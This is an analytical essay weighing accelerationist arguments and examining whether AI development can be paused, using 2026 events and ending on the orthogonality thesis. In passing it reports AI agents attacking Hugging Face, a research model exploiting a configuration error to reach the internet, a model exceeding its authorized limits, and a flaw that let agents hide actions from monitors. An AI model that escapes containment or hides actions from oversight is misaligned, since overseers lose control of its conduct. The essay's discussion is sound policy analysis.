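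The essay on Synthetic Zero is more practical. It recommends "agorism", which means trading outside the state's reach, and "exit", which means leaving institutions instead of reforming them, to anyone who wants to dissolve the state or the rule of multinational monopolies. This advice rests on a value that most people don't share, since they want a state that provides pensions and policing. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that nobody has a reason to care about acceleration unless it serves human interests, and cited the philosopher Ray Brassier's complaint that Land has tactics without a strategy. The objection is good, because a reason to act has to appeal to something the person acting cares about.

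Williams and Srnicek state their aim: "All of us want to work less." They recall that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work three hours a day. Keynes also expected output per person in rich countries to grow four- to eightfold in a century, and he was roughly right. Yet a full-time job still takes about forty hours a week in many of those countries. Technology made short hours possible but did not bring them about, which supports Williams and Srnicek's view that technology is "never sufficient without socio-political action".

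Andreessen (2023) doesn't share the left accelerationists' aim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he writes that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He thinks people are meant to be useful, and expects technology to give them better jobs. He and the left accelerationists both want technology to advance quickly, but for nearly opposite reasons, and facts about how far technology reaches can't settle which of them is right about work.

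Left accelerationism also depends on people controlling technology, which they can barely do if the weak-control claim is true. Williams and Srnicek want "post-capitalist planning", and one of their models is Project Cybersyn, a telex network that linked Chile's state factories to the government in the early 1970s. In October 1972 it helped officials get supplies past a strike by truck owners. A military coup ended the project the next year. Williams and Srnicek fairly blame its failure on the political and technological constraints of the time, but such a short trial shows little about whether planners could run a whole economy.

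If people can steer technology as well as this programme requires, they can also choose to develop some of it slowly. Williams and Srnicek could accept that. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, and call their own kind of acceleration "navigational". Strictly speaking, their argument is for steering technology, and for speeding it up only where that helps people reach their goals.

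### What physics can recommend

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) have tried to derive their recommendation from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and the pseudonymous Bayeslord make this argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Verdon and Bayeslord, 2022). They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On their account, life does this, intelligence does it better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence. They want e/acc to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along.

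The physics comes from Jeremy England, who built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming a tiny system while the molecules around it jostle it at a steady temperature. Crooks compared the probability of the events in the film with the probability of the same events happening in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here *Q* is the heat the system releases into its surroundings, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a change releases no heat, it is as likely to run backwards as forwards. If it releases 10*kT*, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo.

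England asked what happens to particles when an outside source, such as a laser, keeps adding energy to them. Some arrangements absorb more energy than others. The energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and if that energy then escapes as heat, they have too little left to return. After many such one-way steps, the particles may look as if something had designed them to absorb energy from that source. England calls this dissipative adaptation. In one experiment, metal beads in oil under a high voltage gathered into branching shapes that released energy faster than their initial random arrangement. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* reported that the first tests of his hypothesis appeared to show order arising in this way.

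Verdon and Bayeslord claim more than this work supports. Crooks's equation compares the probability of a change with that of its reverse. It doesn't determine which of two different futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily the system can reach each of them. A woodpile would release a great deal of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for decades. England also presents dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis, and warns that energy can leave a system worse at absorbing more of it, as when a glass rings with a singer's note until it shatters. The *Notes* also go too far in calling evolution a special case of the principle. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) suggests only "a possible analogy" with how adaptations arise in living things.

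Better physics wouldn't show that technology should be sped up, because a tendency can be real and still lead to a bad outcome. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The tumour also fits the tendency, since it is good at capturing energy and copying itself.

Verdon and Bayeslord want intelligence and consciousness to increase and spread to the stars, in biological bodies or other ones. They don't value dissipation itself, since they would then have to count setting fire to an oil field as progress. Plenty of people would agree with at least some of their goal, but it is an ethical belief, and there would be exactly as much reason to hold it if England's hypothesis turned out to be false.

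A more modest defence is that whoever resists the tendency will lose to those who go along with it. This is Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It may give a country a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it gives nobody a reason to want the whole race to go faster.

### What prices know

Andreessen relies on markets more than on physics. His values are fairly ordinary. He wants to make "everyone rich, everything cheap, and everything abundant". Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counts 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and calls it a credo for a religion of progress. That describes the style fairly, but Andreessen also makes an argument, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

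In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asked how an economy adjusts when, say, a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, though most of them never learn what happened. A planner who wanted to direct the same changes would have to know what each manufacturer could do without. Much of that knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which customer would accept a substitute, and nobody writes it down. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place.

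The best argument for accelerationism is that weak foresight is a reason to act. If nobody can predict what a technology will be good for, it makes sense to let thousands of people try things and find out. A ministry that trusted Edison's list of uses for the phonograph would have paid for dictation machines, while companies that sold recordings soon learned what customers wanted.

Verdon and Bayeslord also argue from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer by analogy that an economy should improve faster if regulators allow more variety. But fitness in biology just means leaving more surviving offspring, and the nearest equivalent for a firm is growth. A firm may grow by making a better product or by dumping its waste in a river to save money.

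Prices can leave out harm to people other than the buyer and seller. Suppose a factory spends £8 making something that a buyer values at £12, and sells it for £10. The buyer and the factory each gain £2, but the pollution costs the neighbours £5, so every sale leaves people £1 worse off in total. If better machines allow the factory to sell twice as many at the same costs, the loss doubles. A tax of £5 on each item would end the sales unless the factory found a cleaner method. Leaded petrol had the same problem for decades, because drivers didn't pay for the harm its fumes did to children.

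Andreessen replies that technology is the solution to environmental harm, and correctly points out that Americans emit less carbon per person than a century ago. But the population has roughly tripled, so total US emissions have more than doubled, and warming depends on the total. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, add that when a factory becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more instead of using fewer resources. They find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and think that the pressures on AI companies to compete, profit and move fast conflict with safety.

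Hayek's followers can fairly reply that an official who sets a pollution tax has to know how large the harm is, and that this knowledge is scattered too. O'Neill and colleagues want resource caps and want governments to treat AI as a commons, which would take a great deal of such knowledge to do well. But leaving pollution untaxed treats the harm as zero, which is nearly always wrong. Hayek himself accepted part of the objection. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he named deforestation and factory smoke and noise among the harms that the price system can't deal with alone. Andreessen, by contrast, lists "sustainability" and "risk management" among the names of what he calls a campaign against technology and life.

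Hayek's argument also favours many independent experimenters over large companies. Synthetic Zero cites the writer Kevin Carson, who thinks the knowledge problem affects corporations as well as governments. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, and each makes its main decisions at the top.

In another economic argument, Andreessen cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". This is a real reason to want more innovation and to subsidize research, because firms that keep so little of the benefit will do too little research. But the estimate measures how the benefits are shared, not the harms. A company that keeps 2 per cent of the benefits and pays for none of the damage can still profit from something that does more harm than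 good.

### Why hurry the inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues want to speed up full automation even though they think it is inevitable. Unlike Land, they argue separately that it would be good. They expect cures that greatly extend people's lives, material abundance and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and say these gains will "likely far exceed the costs". They don't estimate the costs or explain how people whose labour nobody needs would get a share of the abundance. Still, their argument that automation would be good is explicit enough for readers to dispute.

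Saying that technology is beyond human control conflicts with urging people to accelerate it. The urging is pointless if people can't affect the process. If they can speed it up, they can also make it slower by declining to, and then they have more control than the accelerationist said. Andreessen runs into this problem when he defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", since a law like gravity holds without anyone's help. His manifesto mostly accepts that people have influence, though, since it calls them the masters of technology and describes the future as open.

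Mechanize answers that people can change the speed of technology but not its direction. This is consistent, but it means that people could choose delay, so the case against delay has to rest entirely on the claim that automation would be good. Speed and direction are also hard to separate. If a town in the path of Mechanize's stream needs five years to build a flood wall, it matters a great deal whether the water arrives in four years or six, even though it ends up in the same place.

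A better reply is that speeding technology up is easier than slowing it down. One laboratory can bring a technology forward for everyone by publishing a discovery, whereas a laboratory that keeps quiet delays it only until somebody else makes the same discovery. This is often true, and it helps explain why restraint is hard to organize. But the laboratory has the same amount of influence either way, because if publishing would bring the technology forward by three months, keeping quiet makes it arrive three months later than if the laboratory had published.

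Land could say that urging people to speed up technology is part of the process that speeds it up. His collective at Warwick invented the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help to make themselves real. For example, investors who believe a technology is coming will fund it, which helps bring it about. Accelerationist writing could have a similar effect. But if promoting technology can speed it up, opposing it can presumably slow it down, as the campaign against nuclear power did.

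### Three months

Companies often defend building a dangerous technology by saying that if they don't, others will. Suppose this is true, and that one firm's withdrawal would delay the technology by three months. If the world afterwards is otherwise the same, the firm's choice is worth whatever the technology does in that time:

value of taking part = net benefit per year × years of delay avoided

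By taking part, the firm saves about 100,000 lives if the technology would prevent 400,000 deaths a year, and causes about 100,000 deaths if the technology would cause 400,000 a year. The formula doesn't include how certain the technology is to arrive eventually. Because the firm has rivals, its choice makes a difference for only three months instead of for ever, but a harmful contribution is still harmful.

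Even a very short delay can matter. Mechanize is a small company and might bring full automation forward by no more than a day. But the world produces more than $300 billion worth of goods and services a day, so if automation only doubled output, getting it a day sooner would add over $300 billion, and if it did comparable damage, getting it a day sooner would cost as much. The founders can't say both that the stakes are enormous and that their own choice hardly matters because others would make up the time.

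The three-month delay is hard to estimate. The firm's engineers might join its rivals, which would shorten the delay, or other firms might leave too, which would lengthen it. Each firm also makes its estimate on the assumption that the others will carry on. Ten firms could each be right that their own departure would cause a delay of only three months, yet if all ten left, the delay might be much longer than thirty months, because nobody would remain to take up the work.

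Firms sometimes argue instead that they would build the technology more safely than their rivals would. This is a separate argument, and it can be a good one, but only if the firm really is more careful and its entry doesn't make its rivals hurry.

Some philosophers think the calculation is incomplete. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and do it faster. By this calculation, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, since it matters to George what he himself spends his life doing. Whether or not Williams was right, replaceability in this case favours joining a project to slow it down.

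Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause, not those it could prevent. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. In the first example above, a three-month delay does cause 100,000 deaths. But suppose that releasing the technology also carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 100 million people. If three more months of testing would lower that chance to 0.9 per cent, the delay would save 100,000 lives on average, as many as it loses. If testing would lower it to 0.8 per cent, releasing on time would cause more deaths on average than waiting.

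### Acting without seeing far ahead

Nobody can give figures like 0.9 per cent for most new technologies. Some people think this ignorance calls for caution, while others think the way to learn about a technology is to use it. Either view can be right, depending on the circumstances.

Suppose a new chemical is equally likely to be useful or harmful. If it is useful, it is worth 100 units, or 85 if its makers wait a year before selling it. If it is harmful, it does 80 units of damage, or only 10 if its makers can withdraw it after a year and undo most of the harm.

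| Circumstances | Average result of selling now | Average result of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Makers can withdraw it; tests reveal any harm within a year | 45 | 42.5 |
| Makers can't withdraw it; tests reveal any harm within a year | 10 | 42.5 |
| Makers can't withdraw it; only use reveals any harm | 10 | 2.5 |

In the second row, selling now gives 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. Waiting gives 0.5 × 85 = 42.5, because after a year the makers sell the chemical only if it is useful. Economists call this advantage of waiting *option value*. In the third row, the makers learn nothing by waiting, so they lose a year's benefit and take the same gamble later. If the possible damage were above 100, they would do best never to sell the chemical.

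Foresight is equally poor in all three rows. The best choice differs between them depending on whether people can undo the harm and whether they can learn about it without running the risk.

Medicine has cases on both sides. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve it without better evidence after reports that it damaged adults' nerves. Nobody had yet established the link to birth defects, and few American children were harmed. But Americans learned that the drug caused birth defects from what happened to children elsewhere. If every country had waited without testing the drug's effects in pregnancy, nobody would have found out.

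The same regulator's caution also kept a useful drug from some American patients. It approved beta-blockers for angina and high blood pressure several years after British doctors had begun to prescribe them. Regulators have a reason to worry less about delaying a useful drug than about approving a bad one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and the people whom a delayed drug would have saved usually can't.

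Aircraft designers learned from failures. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet to carry paying passengers, broke up in flight. Engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Later designers used this finding. People can learn this way when each failure is limited and the survivors can stop using the technology, but they might not get the chance if the first serious failure leaves no one able to correct it.

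Andreessen blames the "Precautionary Principle" for unnecessary suffering, and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. That would be true of a rule that banned anything not proved safe. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 is much milder. Under it, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone could accept that and still want nuclear power stations, which Andreessen thinks the principle was invented to stop.

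The physicist David Deutsch, whom Andreessen quotes, has a better argument against caution. He points out that past civilizations failed because they knew too little, and that staying as they were didn't protect them. People today may also face dangers, such as a new disease, that only technology not yet invented could deal with. This is a strong reason to keep acquiring knowledge in general, but it doesn't show that every technology reduces danger. Someone who accepts the argument could still put vaccines and air filters first, as Buterin does.

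The steering part of the weak-control claim also affects the choice, in a direction accelerationists seldom notice. If people can't withdraw a technology once it has spread, its harms are harder to undo, which moves a decision from the first row of the table to the second or third. So the less control people will have later, the more it matters what they do while they still have some. If they never have any, there is no point in asking what they should do. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o because the model ran on the company's own computers, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

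## Do the claims show that advanced AI cannot be stopped or slowed?

People who call advanced AI unstoppable may mean four different things, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it eventually | It is possible and profitable, and no ban can cover every capable country for good |
| Someone will build it soon | Few obstacles remain, or forecasts of its date have a good record |
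| No one can delay it | Attempts to slow it fail, or rivals make up the lost time |
| No one can shape how people build and use it | Laws, company policies and customers make no difference to what AI does |

A technology that will arrive eventually may still be a long way off. Many physicists expect fusion power stations to work one day, but the expected date has slipped for decades. A technology that is certain to arrive can also be easy to delay. For example, objectors might hold up a town's railway for ten years even if it is sure to be built in the end.

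Accelerationism's two main claims don't imply any of these four. Technology can affect every part of life even if some possible technologies are never built. People who barely control technology may still be able to delay it by a few years and influence how it is used. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, argue mainly that someone will build advanced AI eventually. They give no date and accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate it.

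### Will machines that replace workers win?

Mechanize's founders argue that full automation is inevitable, meaning AI and robots will do virtually all the work people now do. They start from the premise that a machine can in principle do any task. At first, they expect AI only to help workers, because it can't yet do whole jobs. Once it can, systems that need no worker will have a large advantage over tools that do. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Companies that use such systems will do better than those that don't, and any country that refuses AI will fall far behind.

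The premise is plausible if it means only that such machines are physically possible. But it doesn't account for what they would cost or for customers who want a person. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet far more people follow tournaments between humans than between programs.

The advantage of removing the worker is also less certain than the cleaning example suggests. Suppose a cleaner earns £15 an hour and spends twenty minutes on each room, so a room costs £5 in wages. A machine that needs her for only one minute a room cuts this to 25p. Replacing her completely then saves her employer only another 25p a room. He may not bother if the work she does in that last minute, perhaps deciding whether a scrap of paper is rubbish, would require a very expensive robot.

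Mechanize could answer that the saving is small for one room but large for a whole economy. If each room still takes a minute of human time, a country's cleaners can clean at most twenty times as many rooms as before. As machines make everything else cheap, those human minutes become the scarce resource, so wages for them rise, and so does the reward for replacing them. This is a good answer for trades whose output people want far more of. That might well be true of medical research, but hardly anyone wants twenty times as many clean rooms.

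The argument also depends on competition, and many employers face little of it. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since the line opened in 1968, but each still carries an operator, who closes the doors and starts the train. Lille opened a metro with no drivers in 1983, and other cities followed. London has not had to copy them, because its trains do not compete with theirs for passengers. Schools, courts and police forces are in a similar position, whereas a firm that makes cloth or software has to match its rivals' costs.

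The pressure countries face depends on how fast AI makes them grow. If one economy grows by 5 per cent a year and another of the same size by 3 per cent, the first will be about a fifth larger after ten years. A rich country might accept that, as several already accept lower incomes in return for longer holidays. If the first instead grows by 30 per cent a year, it will be about ten times as large, which could be dangerous for the other if the two are enemies. But even then the slower country needs to adopt AI only where it adds most to growth and military strength. It could automate its factories and laboratories and still keep human judges.

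Mechanize's argument is therefore a good reason to expect much automation in competitive industries if AI becomes capable enough, but a much weaker reason to expect machines to take over virtually every job.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known opposing view six months before Mechanize's essay. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. It separates stages that arguments about AI often treat as one: researchers find new methods, developers turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organizations rearrange their work around them. The last stages can take decades because they depend on how fast people and institutions change.

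One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is hospital software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers studied it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals careful about what they adopt next. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

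They disagree with Mechanize most about control. As machines take over more tasks, they expect more people to have jobs telling AI what to do and checking the results. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and expect law, insurance and customers' caution to shape AI as they shaped earlier technologies.

Their evidence is strong on how slowly technology spreads through hospitals and offices, but weaker on how fast companies can build more capable AI. A company that trains a new model can use it in its own research the next day, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. So very capable AI might arrive quickly even if its effects on most jobs came slowly. Its quick arrival would make it harder to prevent, but the slow effects would give legislators more time to decide how people may use it.

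Fisher and Severini think well-informed people disagree so much about this for reasons that are more philosophical than technical. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and the other camp "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will keep accelerating or level off. Fisher and Severini say that none of the camps' answers can be proved scientifically.

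They find weak evidence on both sides. Nick Bostrom supported his expectation of human-level AI by the middle of the century with surveys of experts. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. These respondents probably already took human-level AI seriously. On the other side, the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth eventually levels off, fitted a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

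Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in a coming transformation pressures people to reach it first. If so, the belief would work like one of the Warwick collective's hyperstitions, and some of the speed that accelerationists cite as evidence may result from what people believe about AI.

But the two political scientists go too far if they mean that evidence can't help. Economists, for example, have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Events in the second half of 2026 have also partly answered the question of whether companies can slow down.

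### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run did not start until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks.

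The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that no AI company had formally agreed to anything. Drivers obey the flag because officials penalize those who don't, and the AI companies had no such officials.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026), the company says it set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws in software it was using. The company fixed these and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*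 (2026), resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's managers acted quickly in September and stopped training for most of the last ten days of the month. This counts against Land's view that acceleration leaves people too little time to decide. A handful of people could make the decision, and they controlled the computers. A legislature would have taken much longer, so how fast people can respond depends partly on who has to agree.

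By then, AI companies were publicly arguing for slowing down. An open letter titled "Pacing the frontier" had already appeared when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he explained that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

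His company, Anthropic, went further in November, when it put off pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence that a company can slow down in advance than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures.

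*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on the critical software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the reason given in the prospectus was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anthropic has a commercial interest in protecting the weights, so the delay doesn't show that it would hold back against its own interests.

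Work on capabilities did not stop either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided to shelve it, so the decision delayed the model's public use rather than its development.

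### What rivals do with the time

A pause by one company delays AI as a whole only if other companies don't make up for it. Anthropic recognized this in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition may help explain why the company felt able to wait in November. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the model Claude Mythos from February to June. A company with a lead can give up part of it and still be ahead, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind, so it has less reason to stop.

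OpenAI has the same problem. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause did hurt the company's competitive position and that OpenAI did not know what standards its rivals were applying. They have an interest in making that harm look large, but a company that can't see what its rivals are doing has less reason to pause again.

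The American government has not solved this problem for them. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors could tell the companies more about one another's safety, but none of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI.

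Pressure also comes from abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If the lead is six and a half months, OpenAI's eleven days are about a twentieth of it and Anthropic's six weeks are about a fifth. If every American company worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would disappear in thirteen months.

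ChinaTalk argues that if American companies developed new models more slowly, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and read what American researchers publish. Without these advantages, they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind, though the exact figures are uncertain. The argument is still a real objection to the assumption that rivals always make up lost time, and it also applies to American companies that learn from one another.

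Amodei's year or two is still longer than the current American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even this is too little. He works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. No American lead would last that long, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a deal with China. If China refused, he would want development to resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. The day before Lifland's reply, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Both men still have reason to want China's cooperation if the delay is to last for years.

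### Laws, chips and talks

Laws can remove some of the disadvantage of slowing down, because they bind rivals too. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, bans some uses of AI. Since August 2025 it has also required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

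American states have also passed laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Such laws can shape how companies develop AI only if regulators can tell good compliance from bad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He worries that less careful companies could write impressive reports that changed nothing.

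Amodei wants a stronger federal law. Under his proposal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), regulators could block the training or release of a model, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The effect of the wait would depend on how much the newest model contributes to development. If a company takes six months to develop each model and can do nothing useful without the newest one, a 90-day wait could stretch that to nine months. The wait would cause very little delay if the previous model did almost as well.

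OpenAI prefers an agreement in which companies would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limits as safety improves. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

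Governments have had a larger and longer-lasting effect by restricting chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Anthropic, which wants democracies to keep their lead over China, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Barnett and colleagues give a historical reason to doubt such controls. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled out the designs and other countries built their own industries. Samuel Slater left England for America in 1789 having memorized the design of a spinning machine.

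No one could memorize how to build a modern chip factory. The most advanced chips require machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Smugglers get some chips into China despite export controls, but ChinaTalk still describes Chinese developers as short of chips. So governments can probably slow AI in another country for years. It is unclear how much of China's lag is due to the controls, though, and they may also have encouraged China to develop its own chips. The controls also don't slow AI everywhere, since the country that imposes them can keep developing it.

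The controls also make agreement with China harder. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that "pacing" is a way to protect the American lead. ChinaTalk's finding that the lead might survive a slowdown would strengthen that suspicion. China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

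Still, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold talks by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (2026) lists the aims that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described: to avoid misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. These steps would help to shape AI, and a habit of sharing warnings might make a later treaty easier, but the aims do not include a limit on the pace of development.

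### What a short pause can prove

The pauses of 2026 refute the claim that no one can delay AI at all. Companies stopped training some of their most capable models, even though stopping hurt them, and started again when they chose. An accelerationist might reply that a delay of eleven days hardly matters. That may be true, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that delay is possible, and the question becomes how long a delay can last.

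The pauses do not show that a long or worldwide halt would hold. Each was too short to give a rival much chance to overtake, and each company could end its own pause whenever it liked. No one had to check whether a foreign government was training a model in secret.

Checking what AI developers are doing is difficult even when they cooperate. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the reviewers had not verified this. Inspectors enforcing an international halt would have to check developers who didn't want to be inspected.

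A long halt would also get harder to enforce as methods improved. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. But by one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year in recent years. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years, and inspectors could easily miss a project of that size. The fall would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers use large computers to discover and test better methods. But to keep it slow, governments would have to restrict research as well as large training runs, and research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

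## Do the claims show that AI will escape human control, and that this would be good?

The weak-control claim is about a society's ability to decide which versions of a technology people develop and how they use them. In arguments about AI, "control" can also mean that a single system does what its operator wants and stops when told to. People could steer AI as a whole badly even if every AI system obeyed its operator perfectly.

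Cars come close to this. Nearly all of them turn and stop when their drivers want them to, but nobody chose the traffic jams or the smog. The opposite also happens. In April 1986 the operators of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of it within seconds, but other countries could still decide what to do about nuclear power. Italy held a referendum the next year and then closed all its nuclear power stations.

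A society's weak control over technology and a company's weak control over its own AI system can each lead to the other. A company that fears its rivals may release a system before it knows how to control it, and a system that could resist being shut down might take decisions away from a whole society. But showing that AI will escape its operators requires evidence about AI systems, which the history of bans and treaties doesn't provide.

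### Will an intelligent machine keep its goals?

Land thinks AI will escape its operators because of what intelligence is. He is arguing against the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal.

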